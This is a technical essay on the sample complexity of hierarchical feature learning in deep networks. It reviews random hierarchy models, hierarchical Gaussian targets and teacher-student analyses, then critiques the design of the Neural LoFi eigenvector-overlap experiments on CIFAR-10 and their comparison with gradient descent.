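The value is near 0 when the layer responds the same way to synonyms, and near 1 when swapping synonyms changes the representation as much as replacing the whole string. The swap can happen at any level of the hierarchy. In the small example, a swap at the lowest level turns 12 into 31, and a swap one level up replaces AB with BC and generates new digits for both letters.

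Unlike eigenvector overlap, this measure doesn't require a reference direction. It shows which differences a layer discards, but not which channels carry the information it keeps.

The experiments used convolutional networks with one more layer than the task has levels. In the task with 8 classes, 8 synonyms, 8 features per vocabulary and L = 3, where the strings have 8 symbols, all layers became insensitive to synonyms at the same training-set size, and the test error fell at that size too. Across tasks with other settings, the size at which the second layer became insensitive to lowest-level swaps closely followed n_c mᴸ. So did the size at which the test error dropped below a tenth of the error from random guessing.

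Insensitivity to swaps still began at a different depth for each level. It began in the second layer for the lowest level, in the third for the next level up, and in the fourth for the top level. Features in the trained network therefore became more abstract from layer to layer, even though no layer had needed more data than the others.

The formula suggests why. Once the network has merged the lowest-level synonyms, the remaining task has one level fewer and needs n_c m² = 512 examples. The task above that needs 64. In the terms used above, N₁ is 4,096 and N₂ is 512, so a training set large enough for the network to find the lowest-level features is more than large enough for the rest. The lowest level is the hardest because its symbols are the furthest from the label, and the three random choices in between weaken the correlation.

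This requires depth, since two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings. For the settings above, that number is 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, so 4,096 strings are only one in 4,096 of them. Depth alone is not enough, because deep networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move and the layers learn no new features, also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

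Sharing filters across positions, as convolutional networks do, didn't lower the threshold in the one-step analysis. Averaging over positions reduces the sampling noise, but it reduces the signal by the same factor because each position in the string has its own unrelated correlations with the label. Sharing filters probably helps more with photographs, since a wheel is evidence of a vehicle wherever it appears.

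### From random strings to CIFAR-10

Cagnetta and colleagues use their formula to estimate how many images CIFAR-10 should require. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, the formula gives between 1,250 (10 × 5³) and 33,750 (10 × 15³) images, which they round to between 1,000 and 30,000. They find this comparable to the number modern architectures need.

The agreement is weak evidence, because the numbers of synonyms and levels were chosen as reasonable values rather than measured. With two levels, the same range of synonyms would give 250 to 2,250 images, and with four levels, 6,250 to about 506,000. Merging the ten classes into animals and vehicles would make little difference to the estimate, because the threshold depends on the number of classes multiplied by the number of top-level synonyms per class, and each of the two merged classes would have about five times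 as many of these synonyms.

To remove the signal altogether, Cagnetta and colleagues generated tasks with the same hierarchy but chose rules that made every group of symbols, at every level and position, equally common in every class. The full string still determined the label, but no single group correlated with it. Deep convolutional networks stayed close to random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly when the vocabulary had more than two features. These networks can therefore learn a hierarchical task only if its parts correlate with the label.

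Neural LoFi also depends on correlations of this kind. Suppose each symbol is a vector with a single 1, and the groups are pairs. The product of two entries is then 1 exactly when the corresponding pair appears, so the label-weighted moment matrix measures how strongly each pair correlates with the label. In the version without correlations, those matrix entries contain only noise.

The strings also differ from photographs in that moving one symbol by one place can change the label. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, address this with the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, where each informative feature comes with s₀ blank features and can sit anywhere among them. Shifting the informative feature within that space doesn't change the label, much as a slightly stretched drawing of a dog is still a drawing of a dog.

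Their convolutional networks needed a number of examples proportional to

(s₀ + 1)² n_c mᴸ.

One blank per feature therefore multiplies the requirement by four, and two blanks multiply it by nine. Without shared filters, the factor is (s₀ + 1)ᴸ, along with a constant that also grows with depth. With three levels and two blanks, the factor is 27 instead of 9. Sharing filters helps because the network doesn't have to learn separately that a feature means the same thing at each nearby position.

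The networks became insensitive to these small shifts and to synonyms at the same training-set size. Tomasini and Wyart suggest that this explains an earlier finding on CIFAR-10, that architectures with lower test error also respond less to smooth deformations of the image. In their model, both improvements come from learning the hierarchy, so they can be correlated without one causing the other.

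All of these results rely on every synonym being equally likely. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that if some features were more common than others, there could be several characteristic training-set sizes instead of one.

### Hierarchical Gaussian targets

In another family of tasks, the second layer can be either easier or harder to learn than the first. The simplest member is the multi-index model, in which the inputs are lists of d independent Gaussian numbers and the label depends on a few weighted sums of them. Two-layer networks already learn such functions efficiently, so they reveal little about depth. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, add an intermediate stage:

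1. Project the input onto a set of hidden directions. Their number is dᵉ, where the exponent e is between 0 and 1, so it grows with d but more slowly.
2. Apply a polynomial of degree k to each projection.
3. Add up the results with random weights to get a single number, h.
4. Apply a final function to h to get the label.

The first layer of a network has to find the hidden directions, and the second has to find h. When a three-layer network is trained one layer at a time, about d¹⁺ᵉ examples are provably enough to find the directions and about dᵏᵉ to find h, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of examples needed to fit the final function then hardly grows with d.

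Both exponents can be understood by counting. There are dᵉ directions with d coordinates each, so describing them takes d¹⁺ᵉ numbers. After the network projects the input onto these directions, only dᵉ variables remain, and there are about dᵏᵉ polynomials of degree k in those variables.

Take d = 100 and e = ½, which gives ten hidden directions:

| Degree k | Examples to find the directions (N₁) | Examples to find h, given the directions (N₂) | Order |
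|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | together, at 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | together, at 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 | directions first, then h |

Whether the layers learn together or in turn therefore depends only on the degree of the target's polynomial. The worked example in the 2025 paper, with e = ½ and a polynomial of degree 3, is the borderline case.

Depth reduces the number of examples needed. A method with fixed features, such as a kernel method, needs about dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in the original inputs. For degree 3 and d = 100, that is a million examples, compared with 1,000 for the network. The network needs fewer because the first layer reduces 100 dimensions to ten before the second layer starts learning. The same paper defines deeper versions, in which each stage has fewer features than the last.

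In the proof, the first layer finishes training before the second begins. This determines which layer learns first during training, but not whether it can learn from fewer examples than the second. When k is 2, both layers need the same number of examples to succeed, even though they train one after the other.

The proof doesn't cover joint training, but Dandi and colleagues trained three-layer networks jointly with standard backpropagation and report the same reduction in dimension. Their simulations suggest that the mechanism also operates under joint training, but don't establish that the thresholds stay the same when later layers influence earlier ones.

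### Recovering the weights of a known network

The hidden features can also be the weights of another network. In a teacher-student task, a teacher network with random weights labels random inputs. A student network with the same architecture is trained on the inputs and noisy labels to recover the teacher's weights. Success is measured by the overlap between corresponding weight vectors, defined here as their inner product without squaring.

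Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculate how well the best possible student would do. This student averages the predictions of all possible sets of weights, in proportion to how probable each set is given the data. The calculation covers fully connected networks when the layer widths are proportional to the input dimension d and the number of examples is proportional to d². It uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, and they check the results against simulations.

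With little data, the student can only approximate the teacher's overall function. Once it has enough, its neurons begin to match individual neurons of the teacher, a change called specialisation. In a network with two hidden layers, a tanh activation and output weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the first layer specialises before the second. For inputs of dimension d = 200 and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, the second layer begins to specialise at about 2.8d², or 112,000 examples, after the first has begun. In the model's equations, the second layer's overlap with the teacher can be above zero only if the first layer's is.

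When Barbier and colleagues remove the linear part of the activation function in networks with up to five hidden layers, all layers specialise at the same number of examples. But after the transition, the overlap is highest in the first layer and lowest in the last. A researcher who checked when each layer's overlap first rose above zero would therefore conclude that the layers learn together, but using a threshold of, say, 0.9 could lead to the conclusion that they learn in turn.

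*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) finds the same kind of joint transition in networks with two hidden layers, which also lack a linear part. The best possible student learns nothing until the number of examples reaches a threshold proportional to k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. At that threshold, it learns the first layer and the strongest features of the second in a single jump.

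The two layers jump together because the student can't learn either one without some information about the other. With no information about the first layer's weights, the second layer's inputs are pure noise to the student. The labels, in turn, carry no information about the first layer unless the student has some information about the second layer's weights, which determine how the first layer's outputs affect the label. There is therefore no separate N₁ in this case.

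A linear part lets some of each first-layer neuron's output pass through the second layer as a weighted sum, so each of these neurons directly affects the label. The student can easily learn the size of this effect, one number per neuron, from d² examples. It can then learn what each neuron responds to before learning the second layer's full weight matrix.

Real networks don't fit either analysis exactly. ReLU has a linear part, which favours learning in turn, but it also has a quadratic part, which both calculations for two hidden layers exclude. Barbier and colleagues imposed these restrictions to keep the number of quantities manageable. The theory therefore makes no prediction yet for a deep ReLU network, let alone a convolutional one trained on photographs.

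### The best possible student and a trained one

These calculations give the amount of data a student needs if it has unlimited computing time. A practical algorithm may need far more data and may also change the order in which the layers appear to learn.

Barbier and colleagues tested this in the tanh network with two hidden layers, using equal output weights and 4d² examples. With that many examples, the best possible student specialises in both layers. For larger inputs, a Monte Carlo sampler started from random weights got stuck in a state where only the first layer had specialised. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, got stuck before either layer specialised, although its labels were almost free of noise.

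Given the same number of examples, different methods could learn both layers, only the first or neither. A network trained by gradient descent might learn its layers in turn because the second is harder to optimise, even if the data were sufficient for both.

Most of the simulations that agree with the theory start from the teacher's own weights, since a random start could take too long to reach the right state. They can therefore confirm that the predicted solution is stable and has the predicted error, but not that a student could find it. Nguyen and Barbier start their sampler with the learnable features already in place, and acknowledge that this doesn't test how many features are learnable.

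### Strong features come first

Unequal features make the comparison between layers more complicated. Barbier and colleagues found that neurons with larger output weights specialise first, because the label depends more on them. Nguyen and Barbier give the exact condition for a network with one hidden layer. The best possible student recovers feature i when

(n/d) vᵢ² / (Δ + ε) > λ,

where vᵢ is the feature's output weight, Δ is the variance of the label noise, ε is the student's current prediction error and λ is a constant that depends on the activation function. As n increases, the features cross the threshold one at a time, and each overlap jumps from zero to a positive value. The jumps are abrupt because the analysis assumes an activation with no quadratic part. With ReLU, a single feature has no such transition.

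As with Neural LoFi's emergence threshold, a feature half as strong needs up to four times as many examples. Features that the student hasn't learned yet add to ε and act as noise. Here too, learning the strong features therefore makes the weak ones easier to find.

Suppose the output weights are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The number of recovered features then grows with the square root of n/d, so recovering twice as many features takes four times as much data. The tenth feature may need up to 100 times as many examples as the first, even though both belong to the same layer.

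With two hidden layers, this spread within a layer can be larger than any difference between layers. For example, with the same pattern of output weights, an input dimension of 100 and 100 neurons in each layer, the joint jump comes at about 10,000 examples and includes the whole first layer and about ten features of the second. The other 90 second-layer features follow one by one, and the weakest needs about a million examples. Both estimates ignore constants.

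The two layers appear to learn together if we track only the ten strongest features of the second layer, but the second layer appears to learn much later if we average the overlap over all 100. The same choice arises with real images, where researchers have to decide how many eigenvectors to compare in each layer. A late rise in the second layer could occur because its directions are deeper or only because they are more weakly related to the label, so a fair comparison needs directions of similar strength.

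Test error is a poor way to detect these later features. In the example, the joint jump removes most of the error, and each later feature changes the remaining error by only about 1%. Nguyen and Barbier's predicted error curve has a drop for every new feature, but these drops are too small to see on the plot. A learning curve can therefore look smooth even when dozens of sudden transitions happen inside the network, and finding them requires measuring the features themselves.

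## The CIFAR-10 experiment with eigenvector overlaps

Unlike the artificial tasks, photographs have no known features to check against, so Dandi and colleagues compare the directions they get from a small sample of CIFAR-10 with those from a much larger one. They use the task of telling animals from vehicles and run Neural LoFi instead of training a network by gradient descent, so only the number of images changes.

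### Reference set and random subsets

The experiment has five steps:

1. Draw the random weights for both layers and keep them fixed throughout.
2. Run Neural LoFi on the reference set, the largest set of images in the experiment, and store each layer's leading eigenvectors.
3. Pick a sample size n, draw n images at random from the reference set, and run the whole procedure again on those images alone.
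4. In each layer, compute the overlap between the new eigenvector of rank i and the reference eigenvector of rank i.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 random draws, average the overlaps, and move on to the next sample size.

There is a fully connected version and a convolutional version:

| Setting | Fully connected model | Convolutional model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 2 |
| Images in the reference set | 60,000 | 30,000 |
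| Directions tracked in each layer | 6 | 8 |
| Order of the plotted overlaps | by eigenvalue rank | from largest to smallest within each draw |

These settings come from the paper's list of hyperparameters, but other passages give different ones. A caption describes the fully connected model as having three layers, and an appendix gives 60,000 reference images for both models. That is all of CIFAR-10, including the 10,000 test images. Using the test images does no harm here, because the experiment measures how stable the directions are, not how well a classifier does on new images.

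The code applies the lift before the filter, while the theory applies them in the opposite order. In the convolutional model, the 5,000 random filters act first, so a first-layer eigenvector is a list of 5,000 channel weights, not a pattern of pixels. The code keeps the top 100 directions, and a second set of random filters turns the resulting 100 maps into 5,000 new maps. The second-layer eigenvectors are weights on these new maps.

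Dandi and colleagues also predict an emergence threshold for each direction. They calculate it from the reference set alone, using the reference eigenvalues to estimate the direction's correlation with the label and the effective dimension of its competitors. The prediction doesn't use the small samples, so the experiment could have contradicted it.

### Overlaps and predicted thresholds

Dandi and colleagues report that the overlaps rise sharply near the predicted thresholds in both layers of both models. The plot in their talk slides has a logarithmic axis for n, marked from 10 to 10,000. The plots show the thresholds as dashed lines but don't give their values, and neither does the overview page of IdePHICS's public code, *Neural Low-Degree Filtering (Neural LoFi)*. Readers therefore have to judge by eye how closely the rises match the thresholds.

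Dandi and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test because CIFAR-10 features may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They call the bound "qualitative and not tight" and recommend using it to predict how the thresholds scale, not their absolute values. Even an approximate prediction would be useful, because a single eigendecomposition of a large dataset would indicate roughly how many images each direction needs, without hundreds of smaller runs.

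This claim is about individual directions within each layer. It doesn't imply that second-layer directions as a group need more images than first-layer ones.

The same procedure succeeds on an artificial task with a known answer. Each input consists of d Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on a quadratic function of about √d hidden features, each of which is quadratic in the inputs. The theory predicts that the first layer needs about d²·⁵ examples, or 100,000 for d = 100. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the test error fell and the overlap with the true features rose at around d²·⁵ examples. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold, but Gaussian inputs have much simpler statistics than photographs.

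### Eigenvalues that separate from the noise

Eigenvalues provide another check, which doesn't require matching eigenvectors between samples. Dandi and colleagues computed the full set of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, for a different Neural LoFi model on the same task. This model has two convolutional layers with 512 channels each, followed by a fully connected layer with 512 units. They ran it on 200, 500, 2,000 and 50,000 images.

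Sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues of unimportant directions into a broad cluster around zero, called the bulk. The bulk shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of images, while the eigenvalue of a real direction approaches a fixed value. If the bulk extends to 0.1 at 200 images, it extends to about 0.063 at 500, 0.032 at 2,000 and 0.006 at 50,000. A direction with a true eigenvalue of 0.05 would be hidden in the bulk at 200 and 500 images and stand out at 2,000 and 50,000.

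In the slides, Dandi and colleagues describe how the CIFAR-10 model's leading directions lie inside the bulk when there are few images, and how their eigenvalues separate from it as the number of images grows. This supports the explanation in terms of signal and noise but does not show exactly where the transitions occur. The largest gap between sample sizes is 25-fold, from 2,000 to 50,000, and many directions could emerge unobserved within it.

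The layers are also hard to compare because part of the difference between their spectra at small n comes from the number of activation vectors each layer produces. The fully connected layer produces one per image, so at n = 200 at most 200 of its matrix's 512 eigenvalues are nonzero. A convolutional layer produces one at every position, so its matrix can have many more nonzero eigenvalues.

A separated eigenvalue may not have much to do with the label. The theory subtracts the average label, −0.2, before computing the matrix, but the implementation notes give the targets as +1 and −1 and don't mention this step. If it was skipped, the matrix contains an extra term, −0.2 times the ordinary second-moment matrix. A direction with the same average squared activation for animals and vehicles would then have an eigenvalue of −0.2 times that average instead of zero.

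ReLU makes this a practical concern. In a wide layer of random ReLU features, about 32% of an activation vector's squared length lies along the direction that weights all channels equally. The feature along this direction is proportional to the overall size of the input, which for a patch of pixels depends largely on brightness. If the labels aren't centred, this direction can have a large eigenvalue even if brightness is useless for the task. Its emergence threshold could also be very low. If the correlation is one fifth of the feature's variance and the noise is on the scale of that variance, the formula gives a threshold of 25 times the effective dimension, or 125 images for an effective dimension of 5.

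Test error gives some support that doesn't depend on eigenvectors or eigenvalues. In the fully connected model, Dandi and colleagues varied the number of directions that the first two layers kept. Keeping too few or too many raised the test error. As the training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000 images, the best number of directions increased or stayed the same. We would expect this if weaker directions become reliable only with more data. However, many regression methods can use more components when they have more data, so the result isn't specific evidence for the emergence formula.

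### First-layer filters

Dandi and colleagues applied the label-weighted calculation directly to the pixels in another convolutional model. The first layer's filters cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so each has 27 weights and can be displayed as a small colour image. Using 50,000 photographs, they obtained a leading filter that responds to colour, followed by filters that respond to local contrast and edges. Some resemble finite differences, which subtract one pixel from another, and some resemble Laplacians, which compare a pixel with its surroundings.

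They also showed how the sixth-ranked feature responds at successive depths. In early layers it responds to edges and contrast in general, and in later layers only to more specific spatial patterns. A simple calculation without gradient descent is therefore enough to produce filters like those long observed in trained networks.

Labels may have little to do with the filters' shapes, though. Consider three neighbouring pixels in a row, each with variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.8 between the two outer pixels. The eigenvectors of their ordinary covariance matrix, which doesn't use labels, are proportional to:

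- (1, 1.04, 1), which measures brightness;
- (1, 0, −1), which measures the difference between left and right;
- (1, −1.93, 1), which is close to a Laplacian.

The filters' shapes follow largely from mirror symmetry. If photographs and their mirror images are equally common within each class, the label-weighted matrix for these three pixels has the same symmetry. If its eigenvalues are also distinct, each eigenvector either stays the same or changes sign when left and right are swapped. The labels determine how the filters rank and which mixtures of brightness, colour and contrast they contain, but edge-like shapes would appear without them. Comparing the filters with eigenvectors of the unlabelled covariance matrix would show how much the labels contribute.

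The filters also differ from the directions in the overlap experiment, which are mixtures of 5,000 random filters. Because the filters come from a single sample size, they can't be used to tell when a direction emerges.

### Sorting and rank swaps

The overlap curves are the only direct test of the predicted thresholds on CIFAR-10, so their design matters most. Dandi and colleagues point out that eigenvectors can swap ranks and that the bound is loose. The other objections below follow from the design they describe. The numbers used are illustrations, not measurements on CIFAR-10.

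In the convolutional experiment, they sort the eight overlaps from largest to smallest within each draw, then average each rank across draws. The top curve is the average of the largest overlap in each draw, whichever direction produced it. They also sort the eight thresholds and pair the smallest with the top curve, the next smallest with the next curve, and so on. The curves and the thresholds would therefore be in the same order even if the theory had assigned the thresholds to the wrong directions.

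Sorting also separates curves that would otherwise coincide. Suppose all eight directions are equally hard to find, and in each draw every direction independently has an overlap of either 0 or 1. The probability of an overlap of 1 rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, from zero at 500 images to one at 5,000. Without sorting, all eight average curves would be identical and would reach 0.5 at about 1,600 images. With sorting, the top curve reaches 0.5 at about 610 images and the bottom curve at about 4,100, which a reader could easily mistake for eight directions emerging in turn.

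According to the caption, the criterion predicts both the order and the approximate scale of the transitions. The convolutional plot can test the scale, such as whether the rises occur at hundreds or tens of thousands of images, but not the order. It can also partly test the spacing, since nothing forces the thresholds to spread out as widely as the curves.

Dandi and colleagues sort the overlaps to handle eigenvectors that swap ranks, as in the four-image example, but sorting doesn't correct the low overlaps that a swap produces. Suppose a sample recovers all eight directions perfectly but swaps ranks 3 and 4. The overlaps at those two ranks are then zero, because each eigenvector is compared with the wrong reference. If this happens in 30% of draws, the unsorted curves for ranks 3 and 4 level off at 0.7. Sorting moves the zeros to the last two positions, so curves 7 and 8 level off at 0.7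 instead. Matching each eigenvector with the reference eigenvector it most resembles would solve the problem.

The fully connected experiment keeps the original ranks, so it tests the order in which directions emerge, but this test may not be demanding. The ranks come from the sizes of the eigenvalues, and the predicted threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the eigenvalue. The formula therefore predicts that directions emerge in rank order unless the effective dimension or the noise scale changes a lot from one direction to the next. Almost any theory of sampling noise would predict the same order. A rule that used only the eigenvalue, with one constant fitted to all the curves, would be a useful comparison. Including the effective dimension would be justified if it brought the predictions closer to the observed rises than this simpler rule does.

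Dandi and colleagues also note that the next direction to emerge may not be the one with the next largest correlation. Their thresholds do not correct for this.

The error bars don't distinguish these cases. They show the standard error of the mean over 100 draws, which is a tenth of the standard deviation. An average overlap of 0.5 could mean that every sample gives a direction 45 degrees from the reference, or that half the samples match the reference perfectly and the other half have swapped ranks. In the second case the standard error is only 0.05, so the band around the curve looks narrow even though the two halves disagree completely.

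### A reference set that contains the samples

Every small sample is a subset of the reference set, so when n reaches the size of the reference set, N, the two calculations use the same images and the overlap has to be 1. This would be true even if someone randomly shuffled the labels among the photographs.

Below N, the sample and the reference share some of their noise. For any single entry of the label-weighted matrix, the correlation between the sampling error in the subset and the sampling error in the reference set is √(n/N):

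| Images in the subset | Correlation, N = 30,000 | Correlation, N = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.71 |

These are correlations between matrix entries, not eigenvector overlaps. In a matrix of pure noise with many competing directions, the leading eigenvector is very sensitive to small changes, so its overlap may stay low until n is close to N. The overlap could rise earlier if there are only a few strong directions. Shared images are therefore unlikely to explain a sharp rise at a few hundred images, but they could plausibly explain a rise above 10,000. The problem is worse in the convolutional experiment because its reference set is smaller.

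The predicted thresholds have a matching weakness. Suppose a reference eigenvector is entirely accidental, with no true correlation with the label. Its eigenvalue in the reference set is then about the size of the noise floor at N images, r√(D/N). Substituting this for the correlation in the threshold formula gives

n ≈ r²D / (r²D/N) = N.

The formula predicts that the accidental direction will emerge at about N images, which is also where its overlap must reach 1. Prediction and measurement would therefore agree even for a meaningless direction, so agreement is informative only for thresholds far below N.

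The 100 draws at each sample size also share images. Two random subsets of 10,000 images from a reference set of 30,000 have about a third of their images in common. The standard errors therefore understate how much the curves might change with a new set of images.

### Errors inherited by the second layer

The second-layer predictions assume that the first layer is fixed at the one from the reference set, but the experiment recomputes both layers for every sample. Changes in the first layer can therefore also lower a second-layer overlap.

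The plot tracks only eight of the 100 first-layer features that the second layer receives. Even if those eight have settled, many of the other 92 may still be mostly noise and change from sample to sample. Their influence on the second layer depends on how much of the features' total variance they carry.

The signs of the eigenvectors cause a less obvious problem. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so two samples can give the same first-layer direction with opposite signs. The sign doesn't affect the squared overlap in the first layer, but it does affect the second layer. Because the second layer's random weights are fixed, a flipped feature enters every channel with the wrong sign, and ReLU then produces different activations.

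In a very wide layer, Neural LoFi would still find the same second-layer feature, in the sense that every image gets the same number. But the channel weights that produce this feature would be different. We can divide the original channel weights into a part that would stay the same if the random weights on the flipped feature changed sign, and a part that would change sign with them. If the part that changes sign makes up a share s of the squared length, then

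overlap = (1 − 2s)².

For s = 0.1, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.64, and for s = 0.5 it falls to zero, although the feature is the same. Flipping the sign of a weak feature has little effect. Swapping the ranks of two first-layer features can lower the overlap by a similar amount, because each then receives the random weights meant for the other.

The implementation notes don't describe any step that matches signs or ranks between samples. An eigenvalue solver might return consistent signs anyway, especially when the samples are large and their matrices are similar. If second-layer overlaps reach high values at sample sizes well below N, sign flips must be rare or harmless at those sizes.

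Noise in the first layer and unmatched signs both lower the second layer's overlaps, which could make its directions appear to need more images than they do. If the second layer seems to need more images than the first in this experiment, that would be weak evidence that its directions are inherently harder to find.

These errors could also make the predicted thresholds look more accurate than they are. The theory gives an upper limit on the noise, so a predicted threshold may be too high, while inherited errors delay the measured rise. If a prediction were three times too high and inherited errors delayed the rise by a factor of three, the prediction would appear exactly right.

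### What counts as sharp and close

A gradual rise can look sharp on a logarithmic axis. In the planted-direction example with strength 0.5 and a threshold of 400 images, the overlap rises from 0.1 at about 470 images to 0.9 at about 5,800. The number of images grows about 12-fold, but the rise spans less than a third of a logarithmic axis from 10 to 60,000.

Squaring the inner product also changes the shape of the curve. An inner product of 0.3 becomes an overlap of 0.09, so partial alignment at small n is easy to miss on the plot. Even an overlap of 0.9 leaves an angle of 18 degrees between the two directions.

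The logarithmic axis makes it harder to judge whether a rise is close to its threshold. An error of a factor of three shifts a prediction by only about an eighth of the axis's width. The theory omits constants, so it isn't accurate to within a factor of three. If the dashed lines pass through the steepest parts of the curves, these constants must happen to be close to 1. Ratios between thresholds in the same layer are a better test.

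The convolutional model adds uncertainty about what to count as a sample. The theorem assumes one activation vector per image, but here each image provides 1,024. In the slides, Dandi and colleagues count n images with S positions as nS samples. If the formula gave a threshold of 100,000, this could mean 100,000 images or, if positions count as separate samples, about 98. Neighbouring patches are strongly correlated, so the right number lies in between. The formula doesn't determine where, and this uncertainty affects the scale of the thresholds, which is the main thing the sorted plot can test.

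### A stronger version of the experiment

Splitting the photographs into two halves would remove the shared images. One half would provide the reference eigenvectors and the predicted thresholds, and the other the small samples. With all of CIFAR-10, each half would have 30,000 images. The overlap would no longer have to reach 1 when n equals the size of the reference set. If two independent samples each have an overlap of q with the true direction, and their errors point in unrelated directions, their overlap with each other is about q². This would be 0.81 for q = 0.9 and 0.25 for q = 0.5. The new curves would be lower than the published ones, but they would measure whether a direction recurs in new photographs.

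A shuffled-label baseline would show how much of the rise depends on the labels. The whole experiment, including the sorting, would be repeated with labels assigned to photographs at random, keeping the same number in each class. Any order or spacing that still appeared would come from the method of analysis. The labels would have to be centred. Otherwise, the extra term, −0.2 times the second-moment matrix, would remain after shuffling, and its leading eigenvectors might settle after relatively few images even with random labels.

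Measuring a single subspace overlap for all eight directions, instead of eight separate overlaps, would handle nearly equal eigenvalues and rank swaps among the eight. For random directions among 5,000 channels, the expected subspace overlap is 8/5,000, or 0.0016. Real layers have a few directions with much more variance than the rest, so the shuffled-label run would give a more realistic chance level.

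In the second layer, it would be better to compare features than channel weights. One can calculate both sets of features on the same held-out images and measure the overlap between the spaces they span. Dandi and colleagues already use a measure of this kind, on 10,000 held-out images, to compare Neural LoFi with gradient descent. Comparing features would greatly reduce the problem with signs, because in a wide layer the flipped and unflipped versions produce nearly the same features.

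Computing the second layer twice on each sample could separate its own data requirement from the effect of errors in the first layer. One run would use the first layer computed from the same small sample, as in the published experiment, and the other would use the first layer from the reference half. If the second layer's overlaps rose at 1,000 images with the reference first layer but only at 5,000 with the small-sample one, the delay would come from the first layer. If they rose at 5,000 in both runs, the second-layer directions would need that many images even with a well-estimated first layer.

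## Whether networks trained by gradient descent show the same order

The overlap experiment used Neural LoFi, which learns one layer at a time. Gradient descent usually changes all the layers together, so a trained network might find the same directions in a different order, or other directions. Studies of trained networks also often track learning across training steps instead of varying the number of images.

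### Neural LoFi compared with gradient descent

Dandi and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50,000 images of animals and vehicles, and measured how closely its features came to match Neural LoFi's. The hidden units of the two models have no common order, so they compared features instead of weights, using each feature's values on 10,000 held-out images:

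1. For Neural LoFi, take the layer's features before the random lift.
2. For the trained network, take the layer's weight matrix, which has one row per unit, and compute its eight leading right singular vectors. These are the input directions to which the layer's units, as a group, give the most weight.
3. Project the activations from the layer below onto these eight directions.
4. Centre both sets of features, and replace each set with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space.

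The recovery score is the subspace overlap between the two sets:

recovery = (1/8) × the sum of squared inner products over all pairs of unit vectors, one from each set.

The score is 1 if all eight of the network's features are weighted sums of Neural LoFi's features, and 0 if the two sets are perpendicular. Singular vectors suit the comparison because the leading eigenvectors of the label-weighted moment matrix should come to dominate the weights if the theory's approximation of gradient descent holds.

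An untrained network can already score above zero, so Dandi and colleagues plot the gain, (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score). A score that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a gain of 0.5. They average the gain over eight random initializations.

Training one layer at a time, for 200 steps each, produced a staircase of gains. Each layer moved towards Neural LoFi's features during its own 200 steps, and the layers that had finished training stayed roughly where they were. Training all four layers together for 200 steps produced no clean transitions from one layer to the next.

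The training schedule sets the order of the staircase, since each layer's weights can change only during its turn. The rise in the scores is more informative, because it means gradient descent finds some of the same features. Dandi and colleagues take the missing staircase under joint training as support for treating Neural LoFi as a layer-by-layer approximation of early training. Its absence also means that the clearest evidence for Neural LoFi's order comes from networks whose training schedule fixed that order in advance.

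The heights of the steps are hard to compare between layers. According to the figure's caption, Neural LoFi kept 20, 40, 60 and 80 directions in the four layers, but the list of hyperparameters gives 20. A larger set is easier to match by chance. In a space of 100 dimensions, eight random directions would score 0.2 on average against a set of 20 and 0.8 against a set of 80. Subtracting the starting score removes only part of this advantage.

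A perfect score would mean only that Neural LoFi's features include the network's eight strongest. The network could still lack most of Neural LoFi's features, because eight features can span at most eight of 20 dimensions.

Dandi and colleagues report this score only for the fully connected network and only at 50,000 training images, so it doesn't show when directions emerge as the training set grows, or anything about convolutional layers.

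The comparison for convolutional networks used test errors instead, with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images. Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent when there were few images, and early in training when there were more. With more steps, gradient descent overtook it. Gradient descent needed less data and fewer steps to overtake Neural LoFi when it trained all layers together than when it trained them one at a time.

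Dandi and colleagues conclude that Neural LoFi captures features equivalent to those gradient descent learns in the early to middle stages of training. Similar test errors are weak evidence for this, since two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images could disagree on up to 40% of them. The recovery score is better evidence because it compares the features themselves.

### Layers that settle first

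The best-known evidence for a bottom-up order in trained networks comes from *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which compared snapshots of each layer during training with the same layer in the finished network. For each version of a layer, *SVCCA* recorded every unit's responses to a set of images and kept enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. It then found pairs of directions, one from each version, that correlated as strongly as possible, and averaged the correlations. The average is 1 if the retained directions of one version are an invertible linear mixture of those of the other.

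They applied this to a convolutional network and a residual network, which has extra connections that skip over layers, both trained on CIFAR-10. In both, layers closer to the input reached their final form earlier, except for the very top layers. They therefore tried to reduce computation by no longer updating the lowest layer after a certain point in training, then the next lowest, and so on at evenly spaced times. Test accuracy, averaged over ten runs, was slightly better than with ordinary training, so the lower layers evidently didn't need the later updates.

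The measurement is biased towards a bottom-up order, because changing the first layer's weights also changes the second layer's input, while changing the second layer's weights has no direct effect on the first layer's output. The second layer's output would therefore keep changing even if training changed only the first layer, whereas the first layer would look finished from the start if training changed only the second.

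Another difficulty is that averaging over directions gives every retained direction equal weight. Raghu and colleagues found that 25 directions from a fully connected layer of 512 units gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. A layer could therefore seem to be still learning because of directions that make little difference to the network's answer.

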